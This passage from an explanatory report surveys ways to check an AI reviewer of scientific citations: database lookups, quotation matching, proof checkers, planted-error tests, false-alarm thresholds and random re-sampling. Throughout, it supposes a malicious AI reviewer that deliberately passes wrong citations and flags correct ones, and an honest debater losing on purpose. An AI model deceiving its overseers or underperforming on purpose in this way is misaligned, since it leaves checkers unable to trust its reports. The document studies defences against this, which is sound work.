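A debate in which the honest side loses on purpose is close to a consultancy for the wrong answer. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, such a consultancy cut the share of right answers from 61% to 37%. A checker who believes they have heard both sides might be even easier to mislead, but none of these studies measured that.

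## Which checks work without trusting the reviewer?

Some checks give the same result whether the reviewer is honest, careless or malicious, because the checker can run them on the source directly. If a program searches a paper for a quotation, for example, it doesn't matter who supplied the quotation. However, the checks of this kind that take the least effort also prove the least.

| Check | What it proves | What it stops | What can still mislead the checker |
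|---|---|---|---|
| Look the work up in a database | The work exists | Invented references, and false reports that a real work doesn't exist | Any false account of its contents |
| Search the source for the quotation | The source contains these words | Invented quotations | Real quotations that are irrelevant or incomplete |
| Read the surrounding passage | What the quoted sentence refers to | Quotations about a different trial, and omissions from the same passage | Omissions from elsewhere in the source |
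| Read the whole source | Whether anything in it contradicts the claim | Cherry-picked evidence | Disputes about what the claim means, and the reader's own mistakes |

### Database lookups

In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, Janse van Rensburg (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check 2,581 references from 30 documents against three large academic databases and publishers' websites. A reference passed only if its title, authors, year and journal all matched. Checking a doctoral thesis with 916 references took 90 minutes. In 24 published papers from PLOS journals, the audit found between three and five fabricated references, a retracted article, and an identifier that led to a paper on cancer instead of one on economics.

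The audit confirmed an average of 91.7% of the references in the PLOS papers, and Janse van Rensburg puts the false alarm rate below 0.5%. Both figures can be right only if unconfirmed references don't count as flagged. About 100 of the 1,212 references remained unconfirmed, and the listed problems account for at most 30 of them. Many of the other 70 are probably genuine works that the databases don't cover, such as technical reports and papers in other languages. A checker who treated every unconfirmed reference as fabricated could wrongly reject about 6% of the correct references.

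An AI agent ran these lookups and reported the results, so someone who reads only its report is trusting another reviewer. Ordinary code that queries the databases and saves each record avoids this problem. But code can also fail, as İlter's program did when it misread references from PDF files.

In 2026, ICLR used several rounds of human review to catch mistakes made by its system for detecting hallucinated references. The system extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. Among other mistakes, it flagged genuine papers whose foreign titles the submitting authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, examined the flags first, and the program chairs then checked every flagged reference. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. The conference rejected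 papers with confirmed hallucinated references, and authors could appeal.

These steps protect authors against false alarms, but they don't help with missed errors, because people examined only the references the system had flagged.

### Quotation matching

An exact search for a quotation in its source can miss a genuine quotation because of line breaks or formatting. Developers therefore relax the search, but each change can let altered quotations through.

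*GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, sorts quotations into tiers. The strictest requires identical text, and a looser one accepts fragments that all appear in the act but not next to each other. Its developers added the looser tier because the model often joined the opening of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them, which can be a fair way to quote in law.

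The same rule would accept a falsehood in the blood-pressure example. The paper reads, "Blood pressure fell in participants under 60. It did not change in older participants." A reviewer could quote "Blood pressure fell in … older participants", and a program would find both fragments in the paper. A checker should treat a quotation with a gap as unverified until the program has filled in the missing words.

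Approximate matching has a similar weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a paper's contributions are new, compares quotations with sources using the ratio 2*M* / *T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. If a reviewer deletes "not" from "It did not change in older participants", six words match and the two texts contain 13 words in total, so the ratio is 12/13, or 0.92. OpenNovelty accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6. A program that applied this threshold to the ratio alone would accept the altered sentence.

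It is safer to use the match to find the paper's own sentence and show the checker that instead of the reviewer's version, so that the missing "not" is visible again. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a citation-checking system that links each sentence a model returns to a sentence in the source. The system looks first for identical text, then for a pair in which one sentence contains the other, and finally for a sentence that shares enough words. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's sentences fail all three steps.

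The system also needs a rule for quotations it can't find. In OpenNovelty, when the model judges that earlier work refutes a claim of novelty but the program can't find the quoted evidence, the program changes the verdict to "cannot refute". In citation checking, this rule would block a false alarm that rests on an invented passage. The rule should also apply when the reviewer passes a citation, or the reviewer could pass a wrong one without real evidence.

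A stored record lets other people repeat the check later. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for claims that AI agents make. For a citation, it contains the source's address, the exact quotation, the time of retrieval and a hash (a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone edits the file). A program can then fetch the source again and return "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Repeating the check exposes changes made after the review, but it doesn't prevent an attacker who controls the source from planting false text there beforehand.

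A matching program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, but not that it supports the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation from medical guidelines. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the matching test, which allowed minor formatting differences and ellipses, and 98.0% of the model's claims had at least one quotation. But an AI judge that saw only the question, the claim and the quotations found that the quotations fully supported 37.1% of the model's claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%.

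Many of the other claims were probably correct. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. An inadequate quotation is therefore a reason to look further, not proof that the citation is wrong. Strong models now nearly always quote accurately, so passing a quotation check is weak evidence that they have read the source fairly. The check catches more mistakes from weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, for which only 69.0% of quotations passed.

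### The surrounding passage

Reading the sentences around a quotation would expose both deceptions in the blood-pressure example: the irrelevant quotation about the earlier trial and the missing result for older people.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that makes it easier to check the work of AI agents that browse the web. It reopens the pages an agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. When one agent searched for student apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, a user could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

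The model GPT-5.4 chooses which pages to show the user. When the researchers compared its choices with their own on 96 tasks, 80.2% of the pages it chose were relevant, and it found 86.3% of the relevant pages. A user who looks only at the selected pages therefore misses about one relevant page in seven. A citation tool could avoid this kind of selection by always showing the whole paragraph around a quotation.

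Fourteen people used HANSEL for half of their tasks and an ordinary interface with links to the sources for the other half. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were also more confident in their answers with HANSEL (6.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.82 without it).

The gain in accuracy was less clear. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants corrected it in 19 of 28 trials (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, without carefully examining whether those steps were right. Showing evidence in context can evidently save time, but it may also make people overconfident.

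Context also doesn't help if the omitted result is somewhere else, such as in a supplementary table.

### The whole source

*RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that downloads each cited paper and gives a model the full text and the sentence that cites it. The model copies the passages that most clearly support or contradict the claim. Asking for both kinds is sensible because the judges in Xu's experiment often quoted contrary evidence only when asked.

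RefLens's accuracy remains unclear. After a demonstration, 35 students and researchers rated it 4.15 out of 5 for trust and 4.34 for value on average, but Lee and colleagues leave broader tests of accuracy for future work. Users' trust is weak evidence of accuracy, particularly since HANSEL made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

If RefLens finds no passage that contradicts a claim, the checker still has to trust that RefLens didn't miss one. A model's visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what the model has done, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

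Janse van Rensburg acknowledges that an audit based on abstracts can't detect subtle misrepresentation. A checker who doesn't want to trust any model therefore has to read the whole paper.

### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument that is far too long for anyone to read. Proofs written in the language Lean are checked by a small program, the kernel, which tests each step against fixed rules of logic. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

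Nobody had to trust Alpöge or the AI. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement. Several checking programs written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) used the AI agent Claude Code to run checks on all 175,187 parts of the proof. Other people could repeat these checks without the agent, so using it was not a weakness.

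Proof checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that powerful AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026. One defence is to run several independently written checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner created a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement.

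For other theorems, this can be harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the code also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of the statement, but it accepts the statement as well-formed.

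A proof can also be valid but prove something other than the headline result. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary. Taking the code as proof of the conjecture is much the same mistake as taking a real quotation about younger adults as support for "The drug works in adults".

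Code can confirm that a cited passage appears in the source, but someone has to judge whether it supports the claim, so citation checking has no equivalent of the kernel.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

A person who doesn't have time to read every source can estimate how often the reviewer misses unsupported claims. They could take 30 citations they have read, change each claim so that the source no longer supports it, and mix these citations into a longer report for the reviewer to check. If the reviewer catches all 30, its miss rate for errors like these could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

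Suppose a checker plants 30 errors and the reviewer catches them all. A reviewer that misses a share *m* of such errors would do this with probability (1 − *m*)³⁰. If *m* were 10%, the probability would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the checker can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives the same estimate (3/30 = 10%), a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

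| Errors planted | Errors caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 29 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

The same calculation works for false alarms. If the reviewer flags none of 30 citations known to be correct, its false alarm rate is probably below 10%, though a rate near 10% may still be too high for a report with few errors.

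These limits apply only if the reviewer can't recognise the planted cases and those cases resemble the errors the checker is worried about. A model may easily catch a reversed conclusion and still miss an omitted age limit. The planted errors in Leung and colleagues' test were much easier to catch than the models' own mistakes in Cuadron and Gupta's test. The checker should therefore plant subtle errors and, if possible, reuse mistakes an author model has made.

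Planted errors also can't rule out a reviewer that misleads the checker about only one citation.

### Who checks the answer key?

Kadaboina objects that measuring an AI reviewer requires a trusted standard. If the standard has gaps, someone has to improve it by doing the reviewer's job by hand or by finding a better judge, which would also need testing. Kadaboina calls this a *measurement regress* and argues that it affects any system in which one language model judges another.

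A small experiment by Kadaboina used 100 programs from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, each in a supposedly correct version and a version with a planted bug. A panel of three Anthropic models, deciding by majority, caught nearly all the bugs in both collections. But it also flagged 41.7% of the supposedly correct MBPP programs, compared with 5.0% of those from HumanEval. Part of the difference seems to come from real defects in the MBPP programs that their tests had missed. The models' instructions may also have suited one collection better than the other, so Kadaboina doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

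Planted errors test a reviewer more reliably than supposedly correct examples do. Someone who removes an age limit from a correct claim knows the new claim is wrong without another judge confirming it. But a supposedly good citation can contain an error that nobody has noticed.

A few mistakes in the answer key don't make the measurement useless, though. Let *e* be the share of "good" citations that are actually wrong, *f* the reviewer's true false alarm rate, and *c* the share of wrong citations it catches. The measured false alarm rate is then

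(1 − *e*)*f* + *ec*.

If *e* is 10%, *f* is 5% and *c* is 90%, the measured rate is 13.5%, so the reviewer looks much worse than it is. The checker can correct most of this error by rereading only the supposedly good citations that the reviewer flagged, which might be four papers in a set of 30.

The chain of checks can therefore stop with a person who reads a few dozen papers carefully. The checker has to trust that person, but the reading is limited and other people can repeat it. The results can also help to judge the same reviewer on thousands of other citations. The checker has to repeat the test if the model changes or the subject is very different.

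Kadaboina prefers to avoid the regress by removing language models from the check. For citations, that leaves matching quotations against their sources, which can't show that a quotation supports the claim.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

Many AI reviewers can give a score, such as a suspicion level from 0 to 1, as well as a verdict. The checker then has to decide how high a score must be to count as a flag. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for setting this threshold so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit.

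The method is for agents that carry out a task in several steps, with a verifier scoring the work after each one. It uses past tasks with known outcomes to learn which patterns of scores are more typical of failures than of successes. It turns each new pattern into a single number, which rises as failure becomes more likely. It then records the highest number reached in each of a separate set of successful tasks, and sets the alarm threshold so that few successes would ever cross it. Using the highest number matters because an agent that takes many steps has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

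The user chooses the limit on false alarms, *α*, and the acceptable chance that the method fails to meet it, *δ*. The number of successful examples must be at least

log *δ* / log(1 − *α*).

With *α* = 10% and *δ* = 5%, this gives 29 examples, close to the 30 citations in the other test because the arithmetic is the same. With exactly 29, the method would flag a new task only if its number was higher than that of every successful example. Lowering *α* to 1% would require 299 examples.

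In citation checking, each citation could count as a one-step task. To use the method, the checker doesn't need to know how the reviewer produces its scores. But limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed errors, since a reviewer that never flags anything has no false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can limit missed errors instead by swapping the roles of success and failure. With a poor reviewer, this would cause many false alarms.

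As with planted errors, the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones.

### Re-checking a random sample

The checker can also test the reviewer on the report itself by reading the sources for a random sample of the citations the reviewer passed. This helps against the malicious reviewer that flags four correct citations and passes the other 36, including all four wrong ones. If the checker draws the sample after the reviewer has submitted its verdicts, the reviewer can't know which ones the checker will examine.

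If the reviewer passed *N* citations, *K* of them are wrong, and the checker reads the sources for *n*, the chance of finding at least one wrong citation is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *N* = 36, *K* = 4 and *n* = 10, the chance is 1 − C(32, 10) / C(36, 10), or about 75%.

| Passed citations re-checked | Chance of finding an error if 4 of 36 are wrong | If 1 of 36 is wrong |
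|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 14% |
| 10 | 75% | 28% |
| 20 | 97% | 56% |

The 75% chance of finding at least one wrong citation in a sample of ten assumes that the person re-checking recognises every wrong citation they examine. If they recognise only 80% of them, the chance falls to about 65%. Looking again at only the reviewer's quotations would catch far fewer, so the re-check has to include the rest of the source.

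Even if all ten sampled citations are correct, the checker can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than eight of the 36 are wrong.

Sampling works better against a reviewer that misleads repeatedly. If the reviewer approves four wrong citations in each of three similar reports, and the checker samples ten from each, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 98%. Sampling works worst when an attacker cares about only one citation. The checker should therefore always read the sources for the most important claims and sample from the rest.

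### Checking in layers

These checks can be combined, starting with those that take the least effort. Ordinary code looks up every reference, searches for every quotation and retrieves the passage around it. The AI reviewer then judges only whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. A person reads the sources for the flagged citations, the most important claims and a random sample of the others.

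Each layer of checking needs a third verdict, "unresolved", besides "passed" and "failed". If a paper is behind a paywall or missing from the databases, the citation should stay unresolved until someone obtains the source.

The honest reviewer described earlier flagged six of 40 citations, three of them correctly, and passed 34, one of which was wrong. A person who checks the six flagged citations and a random ten of those that passed reads 16 sources instead of 40. They confirm three errors, discover three false alarms, and have a 29% chance of finding the missed error.

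With the malicious reviewer, the person opens 14 sources, finds that all four flags are mistaken, and has a 75% chance of finding at least one wrong citation among the ten sampled passes. Finding one is a good reason to read the sources for all the remaining citations. If the person always does this and recognises every error they read, they will correct three of the four errors on average. But one time in four, the sample will contain no errors, and all four wrong citations will stay in the report.
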